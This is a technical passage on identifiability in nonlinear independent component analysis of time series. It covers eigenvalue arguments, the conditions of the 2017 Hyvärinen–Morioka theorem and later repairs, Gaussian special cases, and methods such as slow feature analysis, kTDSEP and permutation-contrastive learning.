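J(u)⁻¹ M J(u) = Λ,

with M = Q(u, u) Q(v, v) Q(u, v)⁻² and Λ = Ξ(u, u) Ξ(v, v) Ξ(u, v)⁻².

Both M and Λ are diagonal. The equation says that they are similar, which means that they describe the same linear map in two coordinate systems and have the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, and those of Λ are

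λⱼ = ξⱼ(uⱼ, uⱼ) ξⱼ(vⱼ, vⱼ) / ξⱼ(uⱼ, vⱼ)².

Multiplying by J(u) on the left gives M J(u) = J(u) Λ. If mᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of M, the entry in row i and column j reads

(mᵢ − λⱼ) Jᵢⱼ(u) = 0.

Suppose that λ₁, …, λₙ are all different. Then mᵢ can equal at most one of them, so row i of the Jacobian has at most one nonzero entry. It has exactly one, because the Jacobian is invertible and so cannot have a row of zeros. Invertibility also means that no two rows can have their nonzero entries in the same column. Near u, each estimated source therefore depends on only one true source.

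The sources with ½ sech² innovations show how the λⱼ can differ. Let two such sources both have ρ = 0.5, and take u = (0, 0). Then λⱼ = cosh²(vⱼ/2). With v = (2, 1), the two values are 2.38 and 1.27, so J(0, 0) has one nonzero entry in each row. The argument can separate the two sources even though they have exactly the same distribution, because u and v can take any values, including a v with unequal coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the 2017 theorem covers identically distributed sources because it relies on the form of each source's dependence on its past, which does not have to differ between sources.

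For two Gaussian autoregressive sources, by contrast, each ξⱼ is constant, so both λⱼ are 1 for every choice of u and v. The factor mᵢ − λⱼ is then always zero, so the equation does not restrict J(u). Whether the λⱼ can be made to differ depends on how far each source's temporal dependence departs from the Gaussian form, which the next section covers.

### From the Jacobian to the map

The remaining step is to go from the slopes of r to r itself. A suitable v may differ between values of u, and Schell and Oberhauser show that it is enough to find one for each u in a dense set. J is continuous, so at any other point it is a limit of matrices with one nonzero entry per row. Such a limit has at most one nonzero entry in each row, and since J is invertible there too, it has exactly one.

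The position of the nonzero entry must also stay the same from point to point. Suppose that r₁ depended only on s₁ in one place and only on s₂ in another. Somewhere on a path between them the dependence would have to switch, and by continuity both slopes would be zero there, so J would not be invertible. So if r₁ depends on s₁ anywhere, its slope with respect to every other source is zero everywhere, and r₁ is a function of s₁ alone. Its slope with respect to s₁ is continuous and never zero, so r₁ either always rises or always falls as s₁ increases, which gives coordinate-wise recovery.

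This last step assumes that the possible source values form a region without gaps or awkward corners. Stationary independent sources that each range over an interval meet this assumption because their values fill a box. Schell and Oberhauser also consider sources whose range shifts over time, and give an example in which the values form a C. Based on the slopes alone, the estimate of one source could follow a different scale on each arm of the C. In this example, requiring the estimated sources to be independent rules this out.

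### The 2017 theorem

Hyvarinen and Morioka state their theorem for a neural network trained to distinguish real pairs of consecutive readings from pairs with shuffled times. It makes five assumptions:

1. The sources are mutually independent, stationary and ergodic. Ergodic means that averages over one sufficiently long recording converge to the true expected values.
2. Every source is uniformly dependent.
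3. No source is quasi-Gaussian, meaning that its ξ(a, b) cannot be written as c·α(a)·α(b) for a constant c and a function α. (Schell and Oberhauser later found that the proof needs a stricter, local version of this assumption.)
4. The mixing function f is a one-to-one map from n-dimensional space onto itself, and both f and its inverse are twice differentiable.
5. The analyst has unlimited data and trains the network successfully. The network's output has the form Σᵢ Bᵢ(hᵢ(x), hᵢ(x′)), and the functions hᵢ and Bᵢ are flexible enough to approximate any function.

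The theorem concludes that h₁(x(t)), …, hₙ(x(t)) are the original sources, in an unknown order and each transformed by an unknown strictly monotone function.

The fifth assumption takes the place of the independent estimates used in the proof. With unlimited data, the trained network's output converges to the log-ratio log p(x, x′) − log p(x) − log p(x′). Because of the output's form, this log-ratio equals a sum of terms, each involving one coordinate hᵢ at two times. Deriving the Jacobian equation requires only this sum, with Bᵢ in place of P̃ᵢ, so training does not have to make the hᵢ independent. Training does not have to make them invertible either, because if J(u) mapped some direction to zero, the left-hand side of the equation would be singular, whereas uniform dependence makes the right-hand side invertible.

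Schell and Oberhauser's identifiability theorem does not require stationary sources, because it takes the distribution of the observed process as known. Stationarity matters mainly for estimating that distribution from a single recording. The recording contains only one pair of readings for any particular t, and the analyst can pool pairs from different times only if they all have the same distribution.

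### Why one time lag is enough

The theorem assumes the sources are independent over their whole length, but its proof uses only the joint distribution of two consecutive readings. That distribution covers every combination of a current value u and a previous value v, and each combination gives a separate Jacobian equation for the same function r.

With two moments, Lin's count from the previous section gives at least as many conditions as unknowns. For two sources, each point still adds two unknowns, so u and v add four. In the Jacobian equation at (u, v), both off-diagonal entries must be zero, which gives two conditions. The equations at (u, u) and (v, v) are symmetric, so they give one each, for a total of four. With N points, there are 2N unknowns and at least N² conditions. The count does not prove that the solution is unique. For example, when two Gaussian sources have the same ρ,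 many of the conditions are redundant and the rotation remains undetermined.

The two readings can also be further apart in time. Suppose a source interleaves two independent series, one at even times and the other at odd times. Its consecutive values are independent, so ξ is zero at lag 1, but the same proof works at lag 2 if the source meets the conditions there. Hälvä and colleagues allow any two of several observation points, which can be times or places, such as neighbouring positions in an image.

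Several lags together can also succeed where each one alone fails. Since the same r applies at every time, Schell and Oberhauser can take the equations at (u, v), (u, u) and (v, v) from three different pairs of times. Liu's proof keeps u and v fixed and changes only the lag. If Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are the matrices for two lags, and Q₁ and Q₂ the corresponding matrices for the estimated sources, dividing one Jacobian equation by the other removes J(v) at once:

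J(u)ᵀ Q₁ Q₂⁻¹ J(u)⁻ᵀ = Ξ₁ Ξ₂⁻¹.

This equation is another similarity transformation between diagonal matrices, so J(u) has one nonzero entry per row if the ratios on the right are all different. In Liu's version, the derivatives come from the density of one value given all the other values of the same source. The theorem requires that, for some choice of v and other time points, each source's list of derivatives has a nonzero entry and no two sources have proportional lists.

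Gresele and colleagues show that the two consecutive moments in Hyvarinen and Morioka's 2017 theorem are mathematically equivalent to the two recordings in the previous section, except that the 2017 model uses the same mixing function for both moments. The noise condition in the two-recording result does not always imply uniform dependence, so that result also covers some pairs of recordings that the 2017 theorem would exclude.

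## How must the time dependence differ from a Gaussian one?

The eigenvalue argument recovers the sources if some choice of u and v makes λ₁, …, λₙ all different. Each λⱼ depends only on source j, so the question is how a source must depend on its own past for its λ to vary. λ is constant for Gaussian processes and for some non-Gaussian ones.

### The ratio ψ

Take a single source and write a for its current value and b for its previous one. With ξ(a, b) as the mixed derivative of its log-density, λ becomes

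ψ(a, b) = ξ(a, a) ξ(b, b) / ξ(a, b)².

The derivative ξ measures the local strength of the link between the source's previous and current values. Where ξ is positive, a slightly higher previous value raises the odds of a slightly higher current one, and this effect grows with ξ. The ratio ψ compares the link's strength when the source stays at a or stays at b with its strength when the source moves from b to a. If a = b, the ratio is 1.

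In a Gaussian autoregressive source the link is equally strong everywhere, so ψ is always 1. For a quasi-Gaussian source, whose ξ(a, b) has the form c · α(a) · α(b), the numerator and denominator of ψ are both c² α(a)² α(b)², so ψ is again always 1. Conversely, if ψ is always 1 for a uniformly dependent source, then ξ(a, b)² = ξ(a, a) ξ(b, b). Because ξ never changes sign, it follows that ξ(a, b) = ±α(a) α(b) for some function α, which is the quasi-Gaussian form.

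A source with heavier tails behaves differently. Let s(t) = 0.7 s(t−1) + ε(t), where the log-density of the innovation ε is G(u) = −√(1 + u²) plus a constant. This is a Laplace distribution with its peak rounded off. Differentiating G(a − 0.7b) gives

ξ(a, b) = 0.7 / (1 + (a − 0.7b)²)^(3/2).

| Previous value b | ξ(0, 0) | ξ(b, b) | ξ(0, b) | ψ(0, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.9 |
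| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 16 |

From a previous value of 2, the source would reach 1.4 with no innovation, so it needs an innovation of −1.4 to reach 0. After such a large innovation, the previous value is little help in predicting exactly where the source is. The dependence on the previous value is therefore weak when the innovation is large and strong when it is small. For two sources of this kind, with u = (0, 0) and v = (2, 1), the λ values are 16 and 2.9, and this difference is enough to separate the sources at u.

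The theorem does not apply to an exact Laplace innovation, G(u) = −|u|. The second derivative of G is zero everywhere except at the peak, where it does not exist, so the link ξ is zero over whole regions. Replacing |u| by √(δ² + u²) rounds the peak and makes the source eligible for any δ > 0, however small. The exclusion therefore reflects the method of proof more than any real difference between the two series.

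A source can also qualify by a very small margin. The source above has G(u) = −k√(k² + u²) with k = 1, and its innovation approaches a standard normal as k grows. With k = 10 the theorem still holds, but ψ(0, 1) falls from 2.9 to 1.013, which an analyst would have to distinguish from 1 using a finite recording.

For two sources, the eigenvalue step fails at u only if ψ₁(u₁, v₁) = ψ₂(u₂, v₂) for every v. Since v₁ and v₂ vary separately, both sides must be constant, and setting v = u shows that the constant is 1. The argument for linear mixtures had the same form.

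### What may still be Gaussian

The histogram of the source may be Gaussian. Suppose someone replaces s by z = h(s), for a smooth increasing function h, and let ξ_z be the mixed derivative for z. By the chain rule,

ξ(a, b) = ξ_z(h(a), h(b)) · h′(a) · h′(b).

In ψ, the factors h′(a)² and h′(b)² appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and ψ is the same on every scale. Giving the heavy-tailed source a bell-shaped histogram therefore leaves its ψ at 2.9 and 16 at the corresponding pairs of values. The exponential of a Gaussian autoregressive process still has a ψ of 1 everywhere.

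The innovations may be Gaussian too. Let s(t) = m(s(t−1)) + ε(t), with a standard normal innovation and m(b) = 0.9 tanh b, which flattens out for large values. Then ξ(a, b) = m′(b) and

ψ(a, b) = m′(a) / m′(b),

so ψ(0, 1) is about 2.4. Here ξ does split into a function of a (the constant 1) and a function of b, but a quasi-Gaussian source needs the same function α for both values, which is possible only if m is a straight line.

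Assuming that a source has Gaussian innovations does not restrict it unless the innovations are added to a term that depends on the past. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, study economic series that are Markov processes, meaning that the future depends on the past only through the present value. They prove that any such process with a positive transition density can be written as y(t) = g(y(t−1), ε(t)), where the ε(t) are independent standard normals. For a single series, the innovation is the rank of the new value given the previous one, converted to a normal scale. The heavy-tailed source can also be written this way, with Gaussian innovations that enter nonlinearly. The requirement of non-Gaussianity therefore applies to the relation between the source's values at two times.

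Hälvä and colleagues say their version of the condition excludes Gaussian processes and those that a trivial transformation makes Gaussian, but it also excludes a few others. One example is a stationary source whose consecutive values have a joint density proportional to exp(−a⁴ − b⁴ + ab). Its ξ is 1 everywhere, so it is quasi-Gaussian, but no rescaling makes it a Gaussian process. Such a rescaling would have to keep ξ constant, so by the chain rule its slope would be constant, and shifting or stretching the source does not make its histogram Gaussian.

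### The gap in the 2017 proof

Hyvarinen and Morioka assumed that no source is quasi-Gaussian. They define a source as quasi-Gaussian only if the factorisation holds over the whole plane of values (a, b), so a source meets the assumption if the factorisation fails anywhere. The proof, however, needs a suitable v for each u, or at least for a dense set of u, and the assumption does not guarantee one.

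For example, suppose a Gaussian autoregressive source is changed so that it is slightly more likely to jump between the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, in either direction. A small, smooth and symmetric change to the joint density can do this while keeping the series stationary and ξ positive. Then ξ varies inside two small squares of the plane and is constant everywhere else. The source is not quasi-Gaussian by the 2017 definition, but ψ(0, b) is 1 for every b. If two such sources are both at 0, their λ values are equal for every v, so the eigenvalue step gives no information about J(0, 0).

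Hälvä and colleagues suspected that the definition was slightly too weak for the proof. A referee alerted Schell and Oberhauser to the problem, and they consider the third assumption of the 2017 theorem insufficient as stated. Neither group refutes the theorem, and both repair the proof by forbidding the factorisation on every open region instead of only on the plane as a whole.

Indeed, the 2017 theorem also assumes that ξ is nowhere zero, and this offers a second way to close the gap. If a source is not quasi-Gaussian on the whole plane, its ψ differs from 1 somewhere. Since ψ is continuous and equals 1 whenever a = b, it takes a whole interval of values. It is therefore possible to find one pair u and v at which all the λ values are different, and J(u) then has one nonzero entry in each row. For any other point w, the Jacobian equation gives

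J(w) = Q(u, w)⁻¹ J(u)⁻ᵀ Ξ(u, w).

Multiplying a matrix by diagonal matrices does not move its zeros, so J(w) and J(u) have nonzero entries in the same places. In the example, a point where the first source is between 1 and 2 therefore determines which entries of J are nonzero at (0, 0).

### The repaired conditions

The second theorem of Hälvä and colleagues has two conditions on the sources. For two observation times they are:

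- **B1.** For each source, the set of pairs (a, b) where ξ(a, b) = 0 contains no open region.
- **B2.** On any open region of source values, at most one source has a ξ of the form c · α(a) · α(b).

If the sources also range over intervals and f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, the distribution of the observations determines the sources coordinate by coordinate. The theorem also covers more than two observation points. The derivative then involves two of them, and the function α may depend on the source's values at the others.

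B2 allows one quasi-Gaussian source, which the 2017 theorem did not. Suppose the first source is a Gaussian autoregressive process and the second is the heavy-tailed one. Then λ₁ is always 1, while λ₂ is 2.9 at u₂ = 0 and v₂ = 1, and the argument only requires the two values to differ. Comon's theorem for linear mixtures also allows one Gaussian source.

The two conditions can be merged into a slightly stricter rule that no source may have the form c · α(a) · α(b) on any open region, for any c including zero. This rule implies both B1 and B2, because setting c = 0 in the formula gives ξ = 0, but it no longer exempts one source. Hälvä and colleagues note that the 2017 definitions could not be combined in this way, because they treated the plane as a whole.

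Schell and Oberhauser give three alternative conditions, any one of which is sufficient. They call the sources α-, β- or γ-contrastive.

An α-contrastive set of sources meets requirements close to B1 and B2, again with one exemption. As in the previous section, ξ(a, a) must also be nonzero at almost every a. Different pairs of times may cover different regions of source values, as long as the regions together are dense in the set of values the sources can take. This helps with sources that drift, because no single pair of times has to cover the whole range.

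The γ condition asks directly for what the eigenvalue argument uses. For each u in a dense open set there must be some v, and three pairs of times, such that the ratios

ξ₁(u, u) ξ₂(v, v) / ξ₀(u, v)²

differ between all sources, where the subscripts 0, 1 and 2 stand for the three pairs of times. Every α-contrastive set of sources is also γ-contrastive, but the reverse is false. Take two autoregressive sources with Gaussian innovations whose persistence changes with their sign: m has slope 0.3 for values below zero and 0.9 for values above it, with a narrow smooth bend in between. When both values of a source are positive, ξ is constant, so both sources violate B2 there. But ψ(a, b) = m′(a)/m′(b), which is 1/3 when a is negative and b is positive. For u = (−1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the λ values are 1/3 and 1, so the sources can be separated at u. An equally good v exists for every other u outside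 the bend. A source can therefore look Gaussian within each of its regimes and still qualify because the regimes differ.

The β condition compares the strength of the link at two pairs of times, for example one step apart and two steps apart. For each source, ξ(a, a) must be nonzero at both pairs, and its values at the two pairs must not be proportional as functions of a. Every region of source values must contain a smaller region where this holds. A source that is quasi-Gaussian at each lag separately can meet the condition if the function α changes with the lag. Stationary Gaussian processes fail it because their ξ(a, a) does not depend on a at any lag.

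### Gaussian sources

If all sources are Gaussian, a single lag still removes most of the ambiguity. Put each source on its standard normal scale, where ξⱼ is the constant ρⱼ/(1 − ρⱼ²), and assume that no ρⱼ is zero. Fix u in the Jacobian equation and solve for J(v):

J(v) = Q(u, v)⁻¹ A, with A = J(u)⁻ᵀ Ξ.

Q(u, v)⁻¹ is diagonal, so it only multiplies each row of A by a number, and A does not depend on v. The slopes of each estimated source therefore stay in the same proportions everywhere, so each estimated source is a function of one fixed weighted sum of the true sources. This rules out stirring and leaves a linear mixture in which the scale of each output is unknown.

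For quasi-Gaussian sources, the same calculation gives weighted sums of the functions ∫αⱼ(s) ds, one for each source. Hälvä and colleagues attribute this result to a second theorem in the 2017 paper. If at most one of these functions of the sources has a Gaussian distribution, independence at a single moment is enough to separate the sources, by Comon's theorem. For example, the eigenvalue argument fails for two copies of the source with density exp(−a⁴ − b⁴ + ab), but linear ICA can separate them once the nonlinear part has been removed. The remaining difficulty is with sources that are Gaussian processes, perhaps on another scale.

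For them, the analyst can rescale each output to a bell curve, which leaves an ordinary linear mixture of Gaussian series, and then look at correlations across time. Suppose the remaining error is a rotation by 45 degrees. If both sources have ρ = 0.7, the table of covariances between the outputs at time t and at time t−1 is the same before and after the rotation, with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the sources have ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, the rotation changes the table:

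| | Output 1 at t−1 | Output 2 at t−1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 at t | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Output 2 at t | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The off-diagonal terms of size 0.2 reveal the mixing. The analyst recovers the sources, up to order and sign, by finding the rotation that makes these terms zero.

A rotation of the sources may be undetectable at one lag but detectable at another. Let the first source be autoregressive with ρ = 0.7, and let the second follow s(t) = 0.56 s(t−1) + 0.2 s(t−2) + ε(t). Both have an autocorrelation of 0.7 at lag 1, so the rotation cannot be detected at that lag. At lag 2 the autocorrelations are 0.49 and 0.59, and a 45-degree rotation produces off-diagonal terms of about 0.05.

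Hälvä and colleagues combine the 2017 result with a 1997 theorem on linear mixtures by Belouchrani and colleagues. They show that independent Gaussian sources can be recovered from a smooth invertible nonlinear mixture if no two of them have the same autocovariance at every lag. Each source is then known up to a linear change of scale, which is better than coordinate-wise recovery. This improvement is possible because the Gaussian assumption fixes the shape of each source's histogram.

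Schell and Oberhauser reach a similar conclusion by applying the γ condition to several lags. For a stationary Gaussian source with autocorrelation ρ(k) at lag k, ξ is a constant that changes only with the lag:

c(k) = ρ(k) / (1 − ρ(k)²).

The condition holds if there are three lags k, l and m, not necessarily all different, for which c(l) c(m) / c(k)² differs between all sources. If all three lags are equal, the ratio is 1 for every source, so at least two different lags are necessary. For an autoregressive source with coefficient ρ, choosing k = l = 1 and m = 2 gives

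c(2) / c(1) = ρ / (1 + ρ²).

This ratio is 0.34 for ρ = 0.4 and 0.49 for ρ = 0.8, so the two sources qualify. The ratio rises steadily with ρ between −1 and 1, so any two different nonzero coefficients in that range would also qualify.

For Gaussian sources the γ condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, two sources may be moving averages, in which each value is the current innovation plus a fixed fraction of the previous one, with lag-one autocorrelations of 0.2 and 0.4. Both autocorrelations are zero beyond lag 1, so the ratio can only be 1 or 0 and is always the same for both sources, which means they fail the γ condition. But their autocovariances differ at lag 1, and the theorem of Hälvä and colleagues covers them. The eigenvalue argument misses this case because it uses only the density ratio, which no longer contains the single-moment densities. The theorem of Hälvä and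 colleagues also uses the independence of the estimated sources at a single moment.

Schell and Oberhauser call Gaussian processes "generically identifiable", since the exceptions require an exact coincidence between sources. One of their examples is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a continuous-time process that is disturbed by random shocks and reverts to its mean at a rate θ. Readings at regular intervals Δ form a Gaussian autoregressive series with ρ = exp(−θΔ), so sources with different rates have different autocorrelations. Another example is fractional Brownian motion, a family of random walks in which the Hurst index, a number between 0 and 1, sets how smooth the path is. Such sources are identifiable if no two have the same Hurst index.

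If two Gaussian sources have the same autocorrelations at every lag, no one can detect a rotation of them from a recording. Gaussian sources must therefore differ in their dynamics to be identifiable, while non-Gaussian sources need not. Gouriéroux and Lee likewise list different dynamics and non-Gaussian shocks among the conditions that can identify independent hidden factors in economic models. Whether sources are likely to have different dynamics depends on the application. The signals from two gears that turn at different speeds will probably have different autocorrelations, but for two identical bearings under the same load, an engineer would have to rely on non-Gaussian dependence.

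### Checking particular models

In a two-state hidden Markov model, a source switches at random between two unobserved states, and its value at each moment comes from a density γ₀ or γ₁, depending on the state. Hälvä and colleagues prove that such a source meets B1 and B2 if and only if γ₀ and γ₁ are not proportional to each other on any open interval. They assume that both states occur and that the current state carries some information about the next one. The key step is a formula for the link:

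ξ(a, b) = K · W(a) · W(b) / p(a, b)², with W = γ₀γ₁′ − γ₀′γ₁.

Here K is a nonzero constant and p(a, b) is the joint density of two consecutive values. W is zero throughout an interval exactly when the two densities are proportional there. Then a value in the interval gives no new information about the state, and B1 fails. Where W is not zero, the source cannot be quasi-Gaussian. If ξ had the form c · α(a) · α(b) on some region, p(a, b) would also be a function of a times a function of b. The mixed derivative of its logarithm would then be zero, which contradicts ξ ≠ 0.

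Both state densities can be Gaussian. Suppose the source fluctuates around −1 in one state and around 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and remains in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. The factors W cancel in ψ, leaving

ψ(a, b) = p(a, b)⁴ / [p(a, a)² p(b, b)²],

and ψ(−1, 1) is about 0.018. The states may also share a mean and differ only in variance, so that calm and turbulent periods alternate while the direction of each movement is random. W is then zero only at the mean. Such a source violates the uniform dependence that the 2017 theorem requires, but it satisfies B1 and B2.

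Statisticians in finance and insurance often build time series from copulas. A copula is the joint distribution of the ranks of two values, so it describes their dependence without their histograms. Since ψ does not depend on scale, it can be computed from the copula density alone. Schell and Oberhauser verify their α condition for three common families, named after Clayton, Gumbel and Frank. The one they list under Gumbel's name has the density

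C(x, y) = 1 + θ(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)

for ranks x and y between 0 and 1. Differentiating its logarithm gives a link of 4θ/C(x, y)², which is never zero if θ ≠ 0. For θ = 1, ψ between the 10th and the 90th percentile is about 0.002. For a Clayton copula with θ = 1, in which low values are much more closely linked than high ones, it is about 19. With a Gaussian copula ψ is 1 everywhere, because the series is then a Gaussian process at those two times, on some scale.

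The table lists these models. "Qualifies" means that several independent sources of that kind can be separated using one lag, even if they all have the same distribution.

| Source model | Result | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression, smooth non-Gaussian innovations | Qualifies | ξ must not vanish or factorise on any region; the rounded Laplace passes, the exact Laplace does not |
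| Nonlinear autoregression, Gaussian innovations | Qualifies | The slope of m must not be constant on any interval (sufficient, not necessary) |
| Two-state hidden Markov model | Qualifies | The two state densities must not be proportional on any interval |
| Clayton, Gumbel or Frank copula, any smooth histogram | Qualifies | The parameter must avoid a few values at which ξ is zero |
| Gaussian autoregression or Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, different rates | Qualifies only by its autocorrelations | ψ = 1 at any single lag, but the differing autocorrelations expose a rotation |
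| Gaussian processes with the same autocorrelation at every lag | Fails | Every rotation gives an equally good solution |
| One Gaussian source among qualifying non-Gaussian ones | Qualifies | B2 exempts one source |
| Independent draws at each time | Fails | ξ = 0 everywhere |

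## Which learning methods find the sources?

The identifiability theorems assume that the distribution of the readings is known, but an analyst has only a finite recording and needs an algorithm to search for the unmixing function. Some of these algorithms are older than the theorems and rely on simple temporal statistics such as slowness and lagged correlations. Later methods train a neural network on a task that it can solve only by finding the sources.

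### Slow feature analysis

Squaring a sine wave doubles its frequency, and nonlinear distortions of a source usually vary faster than the source itself. Slow feature analysis (SFA), which Wiskott and Sejnowski described in 2002, therefore looks for the slowest functions of the readings. For each output y(t) = g(x(t)) it minimises

Δ(y) = the time average of (dy/dt)²,

while keeping the mean at 0, the variance at 1 and the correlation with all earlier outputs at 0. Without these constraints, a constant output would be the slowest. Since g acts on one reading at a time, the method can't make an output slow by smoothing it. In practice the analyst computes many fixed functions of each reading, such as all polynomials up to some degree, and solves an eigenvalue problem to find their slowest combinations.

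Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, proved what SFA finds when the sources are independent and g is unrestricted. The mixing function then makes no difference, because any function of the readings is also a function of the sources, and vice versa. SFA therefore finds the same outputs as it would if it had the sources as input. Each output is a product of harmonics, which are functions of single sources, and its Δ is the sum of the Δ values of those harmonics. The slowest non-constant harmonic of each source is a monotone function of that source, so an analyst who could pick out these harmonics would have coordinate-wise recovery.

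Picking them out is the difficulty. For Gaussian sources whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, the harmonics are the Hermite polynomials s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and so on, with Δ values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. If s₁ has a Δ of 1 and s₂ has a Δ of 2.5, the slowest outputs are, up to scale:

| Output | Δ |
|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 |
| s₁² − 1 | 2 |
| s₂ | 2.5 |
| s₁³ − 3s₁ | 3 |
| s₁s₂ | 3.5 |

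An analyst who took the first two outputs as the sources would have two versions of s₁ and nothing of s₂.

Sprekeler and colleagues' extension, xSFA, takes the slowest output as the first source, computes many polynomials of it, and subtracts everything that correlates with them from the data. In the example, this removes s₁² − 1 and s₁³ − 3s₁, so s₂ is the slowest remaining signal. Before looking for a third source, the algorithm also removes products of the first two.

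The theorem describes the ideal outputs for stationary, continuously differentiable sources, with unlimited data and an unlimited choice of functions, so it does not guarantee that the algorithm works on a finite recording. It also requires the sources to differ in slowness. If their slowest harmonics have the same Δ, SFA cannot rank them and returns an arbitrary mixture. xSFA therefore cannot separate two sources with identical statistics, although the 2017 theorem covers them if they are suitably non-Gaussian. xSFA can, however, separate Gaussian sources that differ in slowness. Hyvarinen and Morioka describe their proof as the first that is both rigorous and general for temporally dependent sources.

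Sprekeler and colleagues tested xSFA on excerpts from 14 string quartets by Bartók, all from the same CD. They mixed every pair of excerpts with a spiral:

x₁ = (s₂ + 3s₁ + 6) cos(1.5πs₁)

x₂ = (s₂ + 3s₁ + 6) sin(1.5πs₁)

With about half a second of audio, the median correlation with the true source was above 0.99 for the first source extracted and above 0.95 for the second. Given enough training data, the algorithm recovered both sources with a correlation above 0.9 in more than 90% of pairs. The comparison method, MISEP, trains a neural network to make its outputs independent at each moment and ignores their order in time. On the spiral, it converged to outputs that were independent but still mixed the sources, a failure expected from Hyvarinen and Pajunen's 1999 result.

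Results were worse in a test with six artificial sources, where four of the six estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with 100,000 samples. The task was easier than this result suggests, because a linear regression with access to the true sources also reached about 0.9. The estimates of the faster sources were the least accurate, because these sources are extracted later and errors carry over from earlier extractions.

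The amount of data that xSFA needs depends on how similar the sources' Δ values are. To distinguish two sources whose Δ values differ by 5%, Sprekeler and colleagues estimate that the recording must last about (1/0.05)² = 400 correlation times, where a correlation time is roughly how long a signal stays correlated with its past values. For the quartets this is about 4,000 samples, or a tenth of a second. More sources require more data, because there are more products of harmonics, with Δ values closer together, and the algorithm must distinguish each new source from all of them.

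### Kernel-based separation

Another early approach, kTDSEP, turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one in a larger space. In *Kernel Feature Spaces and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, Harmeling, Ziehe and colleagues first map each reading to many nonlinear functions of it, which they define implicitly through a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two readings. They then find a small set of coordinates that describes the mapped data and apply TDSEP to those coordinates. TDSEP is a method that looks for a linear transformation of the signals that removes the correlations between different outputs at several time lags at once.

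In one experiment, Harmeling and colleagues mixed two speech signals as x₁ = s₁ + s₂³ and x₂ = s₁³ + tanh s₂. The mapped data needed 41 coordinates, so TDSEP returned 41 components. The best two had correlations of 0.89 and 0.86 with the original signals, whereas no output of linear TDSEP had a correlation above 0.72. But the researchers picked those two by comparing the components with the true sources, which an analyst with a real recording can't do.

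They offered no proof that the sources would be among the components. One reason to expect this for Gaussian sources is that their Hermite polynomials, and products of these, are uncorrelated with one another at every lag. TDSEP can separate such signals if the mapped data are a linear mixture of them and their autocorrelations differ. The analyst still has to decide which components are sources and which are squares, cubes or products. In a 2003 journal version, Harmeling, Ziehe and colleagues added an automatic selection procedure. When Sprekeler and colleagues applied kTDSEP to the string quartets, it recovered both sources in only 20% of pairs, even with the best settings they could find. In the few failures they examined, the sources were among the components, but the selection procedure had picked the wrong ones.

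### Permutation-contrastive learning

Hyvarinen and Morioka's method, permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), avoids the selection problem because it has exactly as many outputs as there are sources. It has four steps:

1. For each time t, form the real pair (x(t), x(t−1)).
2. For each time t, form a shuffled pair by combining x(t) with a reading from a random time.
3. Train a neural network, by logistic regression, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. Its score for a pair (x, x′) must have the form r(x, x′) = Σᵢ Bᵢ(hᵢ(x), hᵢ(x′)). The hidden units h₁, …, hₙ apply the same functions to both readings, and each Bᵢ is a learned function of two numbers.
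4. Discard the functions Bᵢ and apply the hidden units to every reading. The series hᵢ(x(t)) are the estimated sources.

Logistic regression converts a score r into a probability σ = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) that the pair is real. Suppose that a particular pair has density P among the real pairs and Q among the shuffled ones, and that there are equally many of each. Its contribution to the average loss is

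−P log σ − Q log(1 − σ).

This is smallest when σ = P/(P + Q), which means r = log(P/Q). For example, a pair twice as common in the real order as in the shuffled one should get a probability of 2/3. Shuffling makes the two readings independent, so Q = p(x)p(x′), and the optimal score is the log density ratio that the identifiability proof started from.

A network with an unrestricted score would learn the same ratio, but its hidden units could be any invertible function of the readings. The prescribed form rules most of these out because it contains no term that combines h₁ at one time with h₂ at another. Take two sources that follow s(t) = ρs(t−1) + ε(t) with Laplace innovations of scale 1. The part of the log-ratio that links the two times is

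−|s₁ − ρs₁′| − |s₂ − ρs₂′|.

Suppose that the hidden units are the sources rotated by 45 degrees, and write dᵢ = hᵢ − ρhᵢ′. The same expression then becomes

−√2 · max(|d₁|, |d₂|),

which is not a sum of a function of d₁ and a function of d₂. A classifier with rotated hidden units cannot reproduce the ratio, so it has a higher loss than one whose hidden units follow the sources. If the innovations are Gaussian, however, the rotated expression is −½d₁² − ½d₂², which is again a sum, so the classifier does equally well with either set of hidden units.

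### The two simulations

Hyvarinen and Morioka first tested PCL on 20 sources with Laplace innovations and ρ = 0.7. They mixed the sources with random, invertible neural networks of one to five layers, where one layer gives a linear mixture, and compared PCL with kTDSEP and linear TDSEP. PCL recovered the sources reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, better with longer recordings and worse with more mixing layers. More mixing layers also made the classification task harder to learn.

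TDSEP failed in this simulation even when the mixture was linear. It uses only lagged covariances, which cannot distinguish the sources from a rotation of them because all 20 sources have the same autocorrelation at every lag. Mapping the readings to a larger space does not help either, because applying the same function to any two sources gives the same autocorrelations. Linear ICA based on non-Gaussianity could have separated the linear mixture.

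Two features of the simulation affect how much it shows about the theorem. The innovations had an exact Laplace distribution, which is slightly outside the conditions of the proof. More importantly, the functions Bᵢ were not fully flexible. Each combined the absolute value of a weighted sum of hᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x′) with the square of a linear function of hᵢ(x). The absolute value has exactly the shape of the Laplace log-density, and the square roughly matches the distribution at a single moment. Under the theorem, the analyst can learn the form of the temporal dependence from the data, but in the simulation most of that form was built into the network.

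The second simulation had 10 Gaussian sources, with ρ ranging from 0.4 to 0.8. The hidden units are still linear mixtures of the sources, and TDSEP can finish the separation because the sources' autocorrelations differ. Depth and sample size had similar effects to those in the first simulation. TDSEP alone is enough for the one-layer mixture, but with more layers the classifier must first remove the nonlinearity.

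### Outliers

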